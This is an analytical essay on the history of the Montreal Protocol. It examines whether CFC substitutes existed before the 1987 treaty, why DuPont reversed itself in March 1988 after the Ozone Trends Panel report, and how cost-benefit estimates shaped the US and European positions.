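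The rise was steepest for the leading candidates. Patents mentioning HFC-134a went from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Those mentioning HCFC-123 rose from 2.6 a year to 22.5, and HCFC-141b from 7 to 30. The patents also covered different subjects. For example, lubricant patents had been rare or absent among those mentioning the substitutes, but became important after 1987. This fits the trouble Spauschus had finding an oil for HFC-134a.

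### Did the treaty cause the rise?

Public alarm might also have driven the research, since news of the ozone hole had spread before the treaty. To test this, Dugoua searched EPA's records of 1,001 requests to use a particular substitute for a particular purpose, and identified six molecules whose uses consumers would not notice, such as large industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all six also rose sharply. Dugoua knew of no grant programme that could explain the increase, and the university project that EPA and the power companies helped to fund was far too small to do so.

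The treaty's effects are harder to separate from those of later events. The estimates include the effects of ratification, of the stricter terms that governments agreed in 1990 and 1992, and of national laws. They also include firms' responses to the news of March 1988, when the international Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere and DuPont announced its phase-out. Because the counts are yearly and first rise clearly in 1989, they cannot show whether the rise was a response to the treaty's signing in September 1987 or to the news six months later. The study is strong evidence that innovation followed restrictions and the expectation of more, but weaker evidence about the effect of the signing alone.

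### Would hidden inventions have shown up?

Firms could have made the key inventions before 1987 and kept them secret because CFCs were still cheap and legal. Dugoua reasoned that if so, there would have been a burst of patent applications within a few months of the treaty's signing, because the treaty made substitutes valuable and any firm that delayed risked a competitor patenting the same invention first.

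Dugoua counted the applications month by month and found that they rose gradually over the following two years, with no burst. Firms with earlier patents on the substitutes and firms without any followed mostly similar paths, although a gap opened over time. Of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents. It is very unlikely that the newcomers were filing inventions they had been holding back.

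Secrecy would also have been difficult. Dugoua, drawing on Parson's history, explains that the main remaining task was to prove that a chemical suited a particular use, which a producer could not do without involving its customers. A new way of making the chemical would have been easier to hide, but several firms were working on the same molecules and might have found it too.

Most of DuPont's and Allied's patents date from after 1989, and most of their heavily cited patents date from 1989 to 1991. But in the weeks after the treaty was signed, both companies filed applications that were later cited heavily. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after the signing. Dugoua concludes that the two companies probably had a head start in some technologies.

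Research for an important patent takes more than a few weeks, so some of the work behind the early filings must have come before the treaty was signed. But it could have come after the threat of a treaty. DuPont revived its research programme in 1986, when the prospect of regulation had returned, and a year of work could easily have produced a few good applications by the autumn of 1987. The early filings therefore don't show that DuPont had a finished replacement when it changed its policy in 1986.

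The test could also miss a single decisive breakthrough. It looks for a rise in the number of patents, and such a breakthrough might need only one or two, too few to show up in the monthly totals. If DuPont did have a secret, it would be in those early, heavily cited applications. The stronger argument against a secret is that even after a breakthrough on HFC-134a, DuPont would still have had to test it for toxicity, find an oil for it and build a plant, and it did all of these things after 1987.

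### What patents leave out

Patent counts are a rough guide to the history of CFC substitutes. Many of the most cited patents in Dugoua's collection concern medicine, because the new chemicals also replaced CFCs in inhalers. The most cited patent describes an aerosol containing HFC-134a and the asthma drug salbutamol, a real use of a substitute but one that has little to do with refrigerators.

The choice of molecules probably leads the counts to understate research before 1987. AFEAS drew up its list after the treaty, when some candidates had already failed. HCFC-132b and HCFC-133a, which EPA was still reviewing in March 1987, are not among Dugoua's 14 molecules, so the counts miss patents and articles that dealt only with them. The missing work would have to be extensive to change the overall picture, because HFC-134a, always a leading candidate, also had hardly any patents before 1987.

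A more important omission is the ways firms could cut their use of CFCs without a new molecule. They could plug leaks, recycle, or switch to methods such as water-based cleaning, none of which needs to appear in a patent on an HCFC or an HFC. Dugoua acknowledges that a considerable share of the reductions was cheap from the start and that the cost rose steeply only later. This is the best argument that substitutes were available in 1987. The treaty required a cut of one half, and firms could make part of that cut with methods they already had, but this does not mean they could have given up CFCs altogether.

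### How the companies behaved

Parson reaches much the same conclusion as Dugoua, but from what the companies did during the negotiations. He writes that the American trade association accepted something like a freeze in 1986 because of the scientific evidence of risk, and that its decision was "not a bit about availability of alternatives". When the American delegation then argued for eliminating CFCs, the firms protested loudly that they had never agreed to that, or even to halving them, and that the alternatives were unproven. They kept protesting until early 1988, even as they expanded their own research.

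That is odd behaviour for an industry with a replacement ready to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont wanted regulation in order to create a market for substitutes, yet they report that its officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while EPA favoured ten. DuPont may have been partly concerned about customers with expensive equipment, but it would have had less reason to ask for so long if it had a finished product and hoped to make higher profits from it.

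According to Parson, no firm made a major breakthrough in any important use of CFCs before March 1988. Many breakthroughs came over the next couple of years, and more followed after that. Each concerned a particular chemical in a particular application, with "no single blockbuster". In his view, the crucial advances came after the political decision to cut CFCs by half, and the threat of that decision motivated the research.

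Parson's short reply summarizes his own book and gives few dates for individual advances, but the gradual rise in patents and the late start of joint toxicity testing both fit his account. He also puts the cause slightly earlier than the treaty, saying that firms resumed their research because they expected restrictions, before they knew how strict these would be.

### The promise of a substitute

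Parson thinks substitutes helped the negotiations in only one way, which was that optimism about them helped "a little". When DuPont repeated its discouraging 1979 assessment at the EPA workshop in 1986, environmental advocates and EPA officials presented it more favorably. Most people came away believing that some of the alternatives could probably succeed with several more years of work and at a higher price.

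The same information therefore discouraged regulation in 1979 and encouraged it in 1986. By then, politicians and officials were willing to accept more difficulty and expense. Maxwell and Briscoe give the episode more weight. They write that once industry had conceded it could develop substitutes within five years, the case for a phase-out was much stronger, and EPA and environmental groups began to press for one to be completed within a decade.

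Litfin's chicken-and-egg problem describes this situation well, though it is less circular than it sounds. Regulation had to come before finished substitutes, but it required only the promise of them, and that promise could be based on a 1979 report about chemicals that nobody was developing any more.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who wrote the Dialogue Earth article, quotes Litfin in support of a stronger view. Pielke (2012) argues that the invention of substitutes "helped reconfigure ozone politics to enable effective action". He describes a virtuous circle of small technical advances and small policy steps that began in the 1970s, long before Montreal. His best evidence is DuPont's 1980 patent on a way to make HFC-134a. His argument is weaker for the next six years, because the producers closed their research programmes at the start of the 1980s and Dugoua's counts stay flat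 until 1987. Any such circle had therefore stopped for most of the period before the treaty.

Pielke had earlier given substitutes a smaller role. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, list "the development of effective substitutes" as one of several influences on ozone policy, along with the small number of producers and the efforts of researchers, officials and campaigners. They also describe how American regulators in the 1970s first restricted "nonessential" uses of CFCs, those for which substitutes existed. The regulators deferred the other uses, which were still unrestricted when the treaty negotiations began. This is good evidence that substitutes affected which uses governments tackled first.

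Pielke and Betsill give a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act most of the credit for American regulators' return to the remaining uses of CFCs. The law required EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that would endanger public health or welfare. In 1980 the agency acknowledged that CFCs were dangerous and proposed a freeze, but under President Reagan it did nothing further. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued in November 1984, and in a December 1985 settlement EPA agreed to resume work on regulation and to support international efforts. A new substitute can't have prompted the lawsuit, because the producers had stopped looking for one.

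### Rejecting a single cause

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann thinks it is a mistake to look for one decisive factor. In *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998), he criticizes two common explanations. One is that a chemical company pursued the profits of a market with few competitors, and the other is that a community of experts reached a consensus and governments followed it. In his account, two rival networks of officials, scientists, firms and campaigners fought over policy for years, and one won by drawing away the other's allies until the other network collapsed.

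This helps explain why DuPont's shift in 1986 is easy to misread as that of a company that changed sides because it already had a new product. In his later article, Grundmann gives another reason: American producers had lost their propellant sales and wanted their European competitors to face restrictions too. That motive required no technical advance. Substitutes still matter in an explanation based on alliances, because a firm that expects to have something else to sell is easier to win over. The 1998 article argues against treating profit as the whole explanation but leaves open how large a part it played.

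Pielke has shown that candidate substitutes existed years before the treaty, as did at least one patented process for making the most important of them. Parson and Dugoua have shown that most of the development came after the threat of restrictions returned, and mainly after governments had signed the treaty. These findings are compatible because the producers dropped the candidates around 1980 and resumed work on them only when regulation looked likely.

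The order was less clear for the full phase-out. Falkner calls the 1987 agreement a "partial, and in many ways unsatisfactory" solution. When governments agreed in June 1990 to end production, DuPont was only months away from making HFC-134a commercially, so substitutes could have influenced that decision in a way they could not have influenced the 1987 agreement. Neither side has evidence of what governments would have done in 1987 without any candidate substitutes, because DuPont had already reported in 1979 that alternatives were possible.

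## Why did DuPont reverse itself in March 1988?

New evidence best explains the timing of DuPont's reversal. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused to stop making CFCs. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica, and on 24 March the company announced that it would stop. Its substitutes came no closer to market in those three weeks. But DuPont already expected tighter restrictions and hoped to earn more from the replacements than from CFCs, so scholars disagree about how much difference the evidence made.

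### The promise to stop

DuPont had said since the start of the controversy that it would give up CFCs if scientists showed them to be dangerous. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, officials pledged in 1975 to end production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company's strategy, quotes a New York Times advertisement of 30 June 1975 that offered to stop if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard from ozone depletion. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019), a business history, dates the promise to 1974. In all these versions, DuPont could decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

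Meanwhile the company tried to delay regulation. It and other producers funded $3 million to $5 million of academic research, and it asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other CFC buyers followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. DuPont had hoped to sell a less harmful propellant, but the market and the regulators moved before it could bring one out. Its managers came to believe that activists had distorted public opinion and that policy had followed opinion instead of science.

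The scientific case then seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. DuPont could reasonably say that the condition in its pledge was still unmet.

### A ceiling in 1986

By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for producers' lost American aerosol sales. DuPont expected CFC use to keep rising by several per cent a year. In June 1986 Steed, its environmental manager, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist hired from a government laboratory, worked out what that growth would do to ozone, using models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. Almost every scenario showed a significant loss. Steed and McFarland concluded that production should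 not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

In the public statement that followed in September, DuPont explained why it wanted a ceiling and nothing stricter. It argued that measurements showed "no persistent change" in global ozone over the previous 20 years, and that models predicted no significant change for at least several decades. It was concerned about growth, because emissions at three to five times the current level would cause serious depletion. The statement does not mention the Antarctic ozone hole, which Farman and colleagues had reported 16 months earlier.

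A ceiling on emissions was a sensible policy if current emissions were doing no measurable harm. But if ozone was already falling, holding emissions steady would let chlorine keep accumulating and make the ozone loss worse.

### Three weeks in March

Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, made much the same argument when he answered the three senators on 4 March 1988. In the passage that *Du Pont* quotes, he repeated the 1975 commitment but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that nobody had measured how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. He did not cite a lack of substitutes in that passage.

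Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings. NASA and four other bodies had set up the panel in October 1986 to check two reports from the previous year, one announcing the discovery of the ozone hole and the other suggesting, from satellite data, that ozone was falling by about 1% a year worldwide. More than 100 scientists took part, and they reanalysed nearly all the satellite and ground-based records instead of reviewing published papers.

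The Ozone Trends Panel rejected the satellite result because the instruments' diffuser plate had deteriorated in orbit, and earlier researchers had made unjustified assumptions about how quickly. But the ground stations did show a loss. According to the *Introduction* to the panel's full report, average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986, even after the panel allowed for natural cycles in the sun and the winds. In winter the loss was 2.3% to 6.2%, while most models had predicted 0.8% to 2.0% for roughly the same region.

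The panel was more confident about the cause of ozone loss in Antarctica than in the north. It concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the ozone hole. It wrote that the northern losses "may be due wholly, or in part," to gases such as CFCs.

These findings undermined the argument for a ceiling. DuPont had said in 1986 that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone, and now the best available measurements showed a lasting loss across much of the northern hemisphere. They did not show how much of the loss CFCs had caused, which was the figure Heckert had asked for, so DuPont could have kept insisting on it.

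DuPont could less easily dismiss the panel because McFarland was a member, the only one from industry. He presumably knew roughly what it would conclude before Heckert wrote to the senators, so either he kept the work confidential or his warning did not change Heckert's mind. Once the findings were public, McFarland and Steed told Joseph Glas, the director of the Freon division, that the company had to cut production. They believed the stratosphere could recover only if producers all but eliminated CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that senior management accepted the recommendation in less than a week.

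### The terms of the announcement

On 24 March DuPont promised to phase out "fully halogenated" CFCs, which contain no hydrogen. The promise covered CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113 but left the company free to make HCFCs such as HCFC-22.

The announcement included no timetable, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out the following month when food-packaging companies promised to convert by the end of the year. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology, DuPont said it would stop "as substitutes become available". Later in 1988 Glas described the aim as an "orderly transition" that would end by the turn of the century, according to *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, a summary of his article in a policy journal. He also urged governments to ratify the Montreal Protocol quickly and begin reviewing its terms at once.

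DuPont could promise to stop selling CFCs before substitutes were ready because it did not have to stop until they were. It did not know what would replace CFCs in every use, but it had not committed to leaving customers without a replacement. This limits what the case can show about restraint.

The promise still carried some risk. The Los Angeles Times called it a "high-risk race against time", because if HFC-134a failed its safety tests, DuPont might have to start again while a competitor took the market. Customers were also uneasy, because they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs and DuPont had been their political ally for more than a decade.

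### The case for profit

Maxwell and Briscoe offer the fullest commercial explanation, which begins with the poor state of the CFC business. After the American market for aerosols collapsed, producers had excess factory capacity and could not raise prices. The average CFC price barely changed in real terms for more than ten years, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. By the mid-1980s, CFC-11 and CFC-12 were only marginally profitable.

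The replacements looked like a better business than CFCs. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price, and although they would cost more to make, it hoped for wider profit margins. It planned to sell several chemicals, each tailored to particular uses, in smaller volumes. Few companies could compete, since each product required difficult chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. The major producers also planned to specialize in different compounds, which would limit competition among them.

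No customer would pay more for the new chemicals while CFCs were cheap and legal, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes. *Du Pont* quotes Glas making a similar point, that there was "tremendous market potential" in a $3 billion trade when governments were about to regulate most of it out of existence. James Wilbur, a Wall Street chemical-industry analyst, told The Christian Science Monitor in August 1988 that a complete phase-out should prove a good strategy.

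Some people also cite patents. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, said in 1990 that chemical companies had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs, while the new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont's officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part, and the dates support them on this point. Companies had been selling CFCs since the 1930s, so the basic patents had run out decades before DuPont changed its policy. Their expiry may help explain thin margins, but it can't explain a decision in 1986 or 1988.

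The timing of DuPont's reversal is also hard to explain by profit alone. CFC margins, the expected price of substitutes and the number of capable rivals were all much the same on 24 March 1988, when DuPont reversed itself, as on 4 March, when Heckert answered the senators. If those had been reason enough for a phase-out, Heckert could have agreed to one in his answer.

A full phase-out also may not have been DuPont's most profitable option. The Montreal Protocol had already made CFCs more valuable by limiting supply. EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the resulting shortages, and Wilbur estimated that DuPont's profits from CFCs were 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986. A company interested only in money might have kept to the treaty's 50% cut, sold its remaining CFCs at high prices and introduced substitutes when it chose. But a 50% rise from a low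 base may still have left a modest profit, and DuPont said it would spend most of the money on research into alternatives.

### A small part of a large company

CFCs mattered a good deal to DuPont's Freon division but much less to the company as a whole. The Los Angeles Times valued the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year, and DuPont made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its CFC sales were probably around $650 million. That was roughly 2% of the company's total sales of about $30 billion.

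CFCs provided only a small share of DuPont's income. This weakens the idea that top managers changed course mainly for profit, because even a very successful substitute would have added little to the company's total profits. But it also means that DuPont gave up less than might be expected of the world's largest CFC producer. A company that depended on CFCs for half its income would have faced a much harder choice.

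Falkner describes a similar calculation at Hoechst, the largest German producer, which endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988. CFCs accounted for only 0.5% of its annual turnover of about 40 billion Deutschmarks, and its managers did not want more bad publicity over such a small business. At DuPont, the vice-president for external affairs argued that competitors would announce their own withdrawal if the company hesitated. He wanted DuPont to go first and receive most of the credit. DuPont's reputation mattered to all its other businesses, so it had a commercial reason to act that did not depend on the profits from HFC-134a.

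### The company's own account

DuPont has always maintained that it acted on the science. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the decision during the week the company made it. Heckert later wrote that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". In 2007, McFarland told a House committee that DuPont had committed itself "voluntarily and unilaterally" because of the panel's report and the company's own evaluation of the findings (*Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, 2007).

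These witnesses had an interest in making the company look principled. Bedsole's claim is also weaker evidence than it seems, because managers who had worked out the commercial consequences in 1986 had little need to go over them again. Glas told the New York Times how pleased his children had been when they heard the news, and said that "it felt good" (Abbotts 1990, *Making of the Ozone Hole*). His satisfaction may well have been sincere, but it doesn't show what persuaded the board.

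The dates are better evidence than the recollections. If the lack of finished substitutes had been the obstacle, DuPont should have refused on 24 March as it had on 4 March, because HFC-134a was still years from completing its safety tests. The main change between those dates was in the evidence of ozone loss.

The United States also ratified the Montreal Protocol in March 1988, by a unanimous Senate vote. But ratification committed the country only to the treaty's 50% cut, which DuPont already supported, so it gave the company little reason to go further.

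*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), a study based on more than 35 interviews, also gives scientific evidence a large role, but it stresses the people who conveyed it. It argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the information, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them work out policies. By influencing DuPont and the American government, the network changed the circumstances in which everyone else made their decisions. McFarland's position fits this account well, since he helped assess the evidence and then advised DuPont, which had to act on it.

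Falkner disagrees. He points out that the panel's report did not require any particular policy, and that most industries that used CFCs read the same findings and kept defending the Montreal Protocol as a reasonable compromise. DuPont could have done the same. In his view, it saw where the science was leading and decided to act before the change came.

He is right that the report could not settle the matter alone. His claim that the report offered no conclusive evidence that CFCs destroy ozone is fair for the northern hemisphere, but it understates the panel's conclusions about Antarctica. Unlike its customers, DuPont had publicly promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence became good enough, and it employed a scientist who had helped produce that evidence. Ignoring the report would therefore have hurt DuPont's credibility more than it hurt a refrigerator manufacturer's.

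### Fear of stricter rules

DuPont's managers had worried about American regulation since at least 1986. Steed and Kevin Fay, director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, believed then that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted decisively. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

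DuPont most wanted to avoid a purely American rule because, like the aerosol ban of the 1970s, it would have left European competitors free to keep selling. In 1987 the company told Congress there was no immediate crisis "that demands unilateral regulation". A treaty would also bind its rivals, and the one governments negotiated in Montreal was milder than the rules DuPont feared at home.

The panel's report made stricter rules more likely. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont's officials recognized this at once and expected regulators to bring the timetable forward. Pressure did increase, and by August 1988 a Senate committee was considering a bill to cut CFCs 95% by 1996.

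Yet no American rule required a complete phase-out when DuPont announced one. EPA had pressed for a phase-out before the treaty, but its August 1988 rules only matched the treaty's terms. EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, first said in late September, six months after DuPont's announcement, that countries had to go beyond the treaty and end CFC use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Regulation did not directly force DuPont to act, though the prospect of it may have. Falkner says DuPont hoped that endorsing the goal early would let it work with policymakers to design an "orderly" phase-out.

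This explanation is hard to separate from the company's own, because the report that showed damage to the ozone layer also made new laws more likely. A company that cared only about ozone would have changed its policy in March 1988, but a company worried only about new laws might have done so too. Comparing 4 March with 24 March helps us judge the role of substitutes, but it cannot show which concern mattered more to DuPont.

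### Had DuPont already decided in 1986?

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's managers had in effect made the decision two years before March 1988, though a Harvard Business School case study had called it "very sharp". Once DuPont accepted a ceiling on production, an eventual phase-out was implied, because makers of refrigerators and air conditioners could no longer count on a growing supply of CFCs. They would look for something else, and DuPont would have to provide it. Mike Harris of ICI, a rival with no reason to flatter DuPont, took a similar view of the announcement, saying it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

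If this is right, the panel's findings changed only the date of a phase-out that was coming anyway. DuPont revived its research on replacements in 1986, which supports the argument, since a company planning to sell CFCs indefinitely would have had little use for them.

But its other actions between 1986 and 1988 are hard to reconcile with a settled decision. Its officials had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and had objected to the treaty's cuts, and Heckert was still refusing to stop production less than three weeks before the company promised to do so. DuPont may have believed in 1986 that CFCs had no long-term future without having agreed to give them up. Whether they were phased out in about 12 years or in 30 also made a big difference, because CFCs released in the extra years would stay in the atmosphere for decades.

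The 1986 argument does expose a limit in the comparison of dates. DuPont had known about HFC-134a and the other candidates for years, so it knew of them both when Heckert refused and when it changed its mind. The events of March show that DuPont did not need further progress on substitutes before it acted, but not what it would have done with no candidates at all. In that case, managers might well have hesitated longer.

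DuPont later changed its policy again. In January 1990 it testified that a July 1996 deadline for ending CFC production would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991 it brought its own deadline forward to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. The company was responding to new findings from UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. Unlike in March 1988, it also had HFC-134a to sell. Both the evidence and the substitutes had advanced since its testimony, so the dates don't show which mattered more.

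### Where the profits went

DuPont gained less from the new business than it had hoped. By the end of 1990 Congress had imposed a tax on CFCs to capture some of the windfall producers would otherwise have gained from shortages. McFarland later described it as an escalating tax on newly made material. DuPont had also planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, but Congress set limits on those too, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22.

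Demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 also fell faster than DuPont had anticipated, although it had expected total demand to shrink as aerosol and foam manufacturers turned to other products and service engineers recycled old refrigerant. Electronics firms switched to processes that needed none of DuPont's chemicals, so the company lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

These disappointments are weaker evidence against the profit motive than they first appear. Managers in 1988 acted on what they expected to earn and could not have known what Congress would do two years later. The tax also fell on CFCs and not on their replacements, so it would have helped HFC-134a compete. It reduced the profit from scarcity, but not the main source of profit in Maxwell and Briscoe's argument, which was a new range of chemicals with high prices and few sellers. Maxwell and Briscoe still conclude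 that DuPont and the other large producers benefited substantially from the treaty.

The setbacks are evidence against a cruder version of the story, in which DuPont designed the regulations for its own benefit. Its officials argued against early limits on HCFCs and lost. DuPont had a lot at stake and little control over Congress, so supporting stricter rules was a commercial gamble.

### From DuPont's phase-out to the treaty's

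DuPont's reversal helps explain why governments moved from a 50% cut to a full phase-out. In 1987 neither the producers nor the users of CFCs accepted that ending production was technically or economically feasible. Falkner argues that DuPont's announcement changed the discussion more than any scientific or political development. Once the largest producer endorsed a phase-out, other companies found it harder to call one impossible. By August 1988 two more American producers, Allied-Signal and Pennwalt, had said they would also leave the CFC business.

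The announcement also affected what officials believed about substitutes. Thomas called it an "unmistakable signal" that alternatives could be available in the near future. DuPont's chemists had not reported any breakthrough that month. Thomas inferred this from the company's willingness to commit itself, much as EPA officials had drawn an optimistic conclusion from its technical assessment in 1986. Confidence in the substitutes grew partly because DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs, so that confidence can't be the whole reason for the promise.

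Falkner may give the company too much credit. Governments could read the panel's report, and it would have increased the pressure for a phase-out even if DuPont had said nothing. But the announcement removed the objection that industry would be unable to cope, which the report could not do.

None of this can explain the Montreal Protocol itself, which governments had signed six months before the Ozone Trends Panel reported.

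## Why did governments agree to the cuts?

The United States pressed for cuts in 1987 because its officials expected the benefits to Americans to far exceed the costs. European governments resisted, then accepted a compromise, and the treaty's trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Governments could agree before substitutes were finished, but they had to believe the cost would be bearable. Scholars disagree about how much of the agreement that belief explains.

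### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No world government can make a country join an environmental treaty or stop it from leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) reasoned that such a treaty must therefore enforce itself, which means that each member must do better by staying in than by leaving. He used two models. The first works out together how many countries sign, what terms they accept and how the outsiders behave. In the second, countries face the same choice repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only in ways they would not later prefer to renegotiate. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can achieve little more than they would have achieved without one.

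Each country pays for its own cuts, but all countries share the benefit. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and every ton of pollution avoided is worth $1 to each, or $10 in total. If avoiding a ton costs $6, all ten gain by cutting together, but each would gain more by leaving the cuts to the other nine, so a treaty would be valuable but hard to sustain. If avoiding a ton costs 80 cents, every country will cut for its own sake, so a treaty is easy to sign but adds almost nothing.

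According to one theory, large treaties succeed mainly where cooperation costs countries little, and economists have often cited the Montreal Protocol as an example. Some of the record fits this theory, since many countries reduced their CFC emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required. But they may have done so because they expected the obligations, in which case the treaty deserves some of the credit.

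Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that how many countries can sustain full cooperation depends on the costs and benefits. Three can be too many for some problems, while 200 can count as a small number for others.

Governments weigh costs against benefits, so a cut can look like a bargain because its benefits are enormous, even if the replacements are expensive. The claim that the Montreal Protocol was cheap therefore doesn't mean that substitutes existed, though Dugoua points out that people often read it that way.

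### What the United States expected to gain

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases and which the United States rejected. He argues that American officials judged both treaties mainly by what they would do for Americans. For the Montreal Protocol, he reports EPA's estimates of the costs and benefits to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

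| | All members carry out the treaty | Only the United States does |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits of cutting CFCs came largely from better health. EPA projected that without controls there would be more than five million skin cancer deaths and 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. Halving CFC use would reduce these to 200,000 deaths and two million cases. On these figures, the United States would have gained by acting alone even if the cuts had cost sixty times as much as EPA expected, so the agency could have badly underestimated the price of substitutes and still reached the same conclusion.

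Acting alone would have been a poor long-term policy, though, because other countries' emissions were growing. EPA expected ozone loss in 2050 to be 15.7% with no controls, 10.4% if only the United States made cuts, and 1.9% with the treaty. For 2100, the figures were 50%, 49% and 1.2%. Worldwide participation was therefore worth an extra $2.2 trillion to the United States. This fits only half of Barrett's theory. The largest user did have reason to cut CFCs on its own, as the theory predicts for a successful treaty, but the treaty still added a great deal. The simple version of the theory assumes that all countries are alike, which was not true here.

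Because EPA's figures include benefits in the distant future, they depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists shrink later benefits. Sunstein notes that the rate in this case was relatively low. At 2% a year, a dollar's benefit a century from now counts as 14 cents today, and at 5% it counts as less than one cent.

A second estimate gives some idea of how much the assumptions matter. Working from a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein estimates the treaty's worldwide benefits up to 2060 at about $1.1 trillion and its costs at $235 billion. Those benefits are less than a third of what EPA expected for the United States alone, partly because the calculation stops a century earlier. They still exceed the costs by nearly five to one. But the price of substitutes matters far more at that ratio than at EPA's 170 to one, so a government using the more cautious figures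 would have had more reason to ask what substitutes would cost.

There is good evidence that calculations like EPA's reached the people who made the decision. Within the Reagan administration in 1987, EPA favoured strict controls and the Office of Management and Budget opposed them. The Council of Economic Advisers, which reports to the president, then did its own study and found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either EPA's or industry's cost estimate. A senior participant whom Sunstein quotes called the study a "major break" in the dispute. Since the result held even on industry's figures, officials did not have to trust an optimistic forecast about substitutes.

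Sunstein does give substitutes some role. He thinks low expected costs reduced resistance from firms and the public, which is plausible. He also writes that American industry changed its position in 1986 "apparently" because of progress on safe substitutes. DuPont's research had been stalled for years by then, so he is probably wrong, but his main argument does not depend on this claim.

### Did the calculation decide the matter?

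In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, one of two replies to Sunstein published in a law review in 2008, Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit analysis leaves out ethics and cannot handle deep uncertainty. Magraw, a government official for most of the 1990s, recalled that no commonly accepted analysis had done much to shape American policy on Kyoto. Departments argued from their own mandates and values, and Congress had its own concerns. President George W. Bush said that signing "wouldn't be cool" when a member of his staff asked why he would not do it.

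Magraw was writing about climate change and thought the uncertainties about ozone had been far smaller, but his account of how governments reach decisions also applies to 1987. That year the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals. Fear of skin cancer probably did more than EPA's tables to produce such a lopsided vote. Sunstein himself stresses how easily people can picture the disease, and he claims only that formal studies and informal impressions supported the same conclusion.

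Peter Orszag, who directed the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague there, Dinan, accept in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that governments care about costs and benefits at home. But they object that averages hide the risk of disaster. An analyst who treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as a certain loss of $10 billion misses why people buy insurance. They too had climate change in mind, and neither reply disputes the ozone figures. Their objection strengthens the case for cuts when applied to ozone, because American officials had argued since 1985 that ozone might collapse suddenly. A government might accept high costs to avoid that risk, with or without good substitutes.

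### Europe knew the same chemistry

Europe was less willing than the United States to cut CFCs, even though ICI and Atochem had studied the same family of molecules as DuPont in the 1970s and European governments could still make the easy cut in propellants. This suggests that knowing of candidate substitutes was not enough to produce restraint.

Yet the European Community, then twelve countries, was the main opponent of controls. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Richard Benedick (2005) says that the Community based its position largely on the "self-serving data and contentions" of a few companies, including ICI, Atochem and Hoechst. Company executives often served on official delegations, and the Americans once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick also recalls that in 1985 the British government,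 for what he considers political reasons, stopped funding the Antarctic team that had discovered the ozone hole. American chemical companies took over the funding through their trade association because they wanted the scientific question settled either way.

Benedick spent years negotiating against these companies and may be unfair to them, but Sunstein also finds commercial motives for the European position. CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign currency, and the British government listened closely to ICI. The European public was mostly indifferent. In 1983 the United States proposed that other countries ban CFC propellants, as it had already done. Americans would have gained from the ban at almost no extra cost, while European producers would have lost a large market.

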